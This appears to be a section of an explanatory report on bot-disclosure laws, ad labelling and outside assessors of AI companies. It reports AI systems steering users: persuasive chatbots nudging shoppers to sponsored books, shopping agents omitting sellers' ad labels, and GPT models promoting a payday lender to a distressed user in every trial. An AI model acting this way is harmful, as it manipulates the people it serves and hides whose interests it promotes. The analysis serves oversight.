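Several laws now require bots to identify themselves. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that users know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. Since 2019, California has prohibited bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A second California law, in force since January 2026, requires makers of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might be misled.

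These rules remove the kind of false signal used in the 2019 experiment, where people cooperated about ten percentage points less with a partner they believed was a bot. In the models, the rules change how willing people are to cooperate but don't make steering easier to notice. Shoppers in the bookshop experiment knew they were using a chatbot, and most of those who used the persuasive version still chose a sponsored book.

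Advertising rules address the problem more directly. As Pouryousef and colleagues explain, the EU's Digital Services Act requires each ad to show that it is an ad, who is behind it and why the user is seeing it. The US Federal Trade Commission requires clear and conspicuous disclosure. In the models, a label lowers the checking cost ε and makes a disguise less likely to work. The bookshop experiment supports the second effect, but the labels had little influence on what people chose.

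Labels may work better on AI agents than on people. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents were less likely to choose a product labelled as sponsored, although the effect weakened when the agent's instructions said it worked for the booking platform. But when an agent shops for someone, it may leave the seller's label out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose that sellers mark each ad in a standard format, so that the user's software can display the label whatever the agent writes. This would lower ε for every user at once, but nobody has tested how users would respond.

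Even a perfect label or price comparison can't help if every product in the category is wrong for the user. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. They argue that neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites would limit this kind of harm, so it is up to the makers to train their models not to cause it.

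*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* notes that companies often defend secrecy by citing trade secrets or the danger that people will game their systems. The same arguments can hide self-serving conduct. Since secrecy can sometimes benefit customers, as in Waizmann's model, someone has to examine the system to find out whether secrecy is helping customers or hiding such conduct.

### Outside assessors

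In late 2026, two leading AI companies gave outsiders unusually close access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

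In the models, assessors raise the chance that someone detects a bad maker, without any user having to pay ε. They can also make the large matched comparisons needed to find a gap like GPT-6 Astra's. How much they improve detection depends on what they can examine. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, so the company knows in advance which areas they will examine and could take less care in others.

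The assessors' incentives matter too. In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, regulators stop enforcing the rules unless their funding depends on doing so. Outside assessors need a company's permission to work inside it, which could make them reluctant to publish damaging findings. But they also need a reputation for independence, which gives them a reason to publish. It is too early to tell which influence is stronger, or whether companies will build their systems differently because assessors are present.

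These arrangements also reach only a few large companies. Pouryousef and colleagues studied tool servers and found that the operators themselves had inserted at least 54% of the ads the researchers could analyse. A closely examined company's assistant could still pass a user an unlabelled ad from a server that no assessor has ever looked at.
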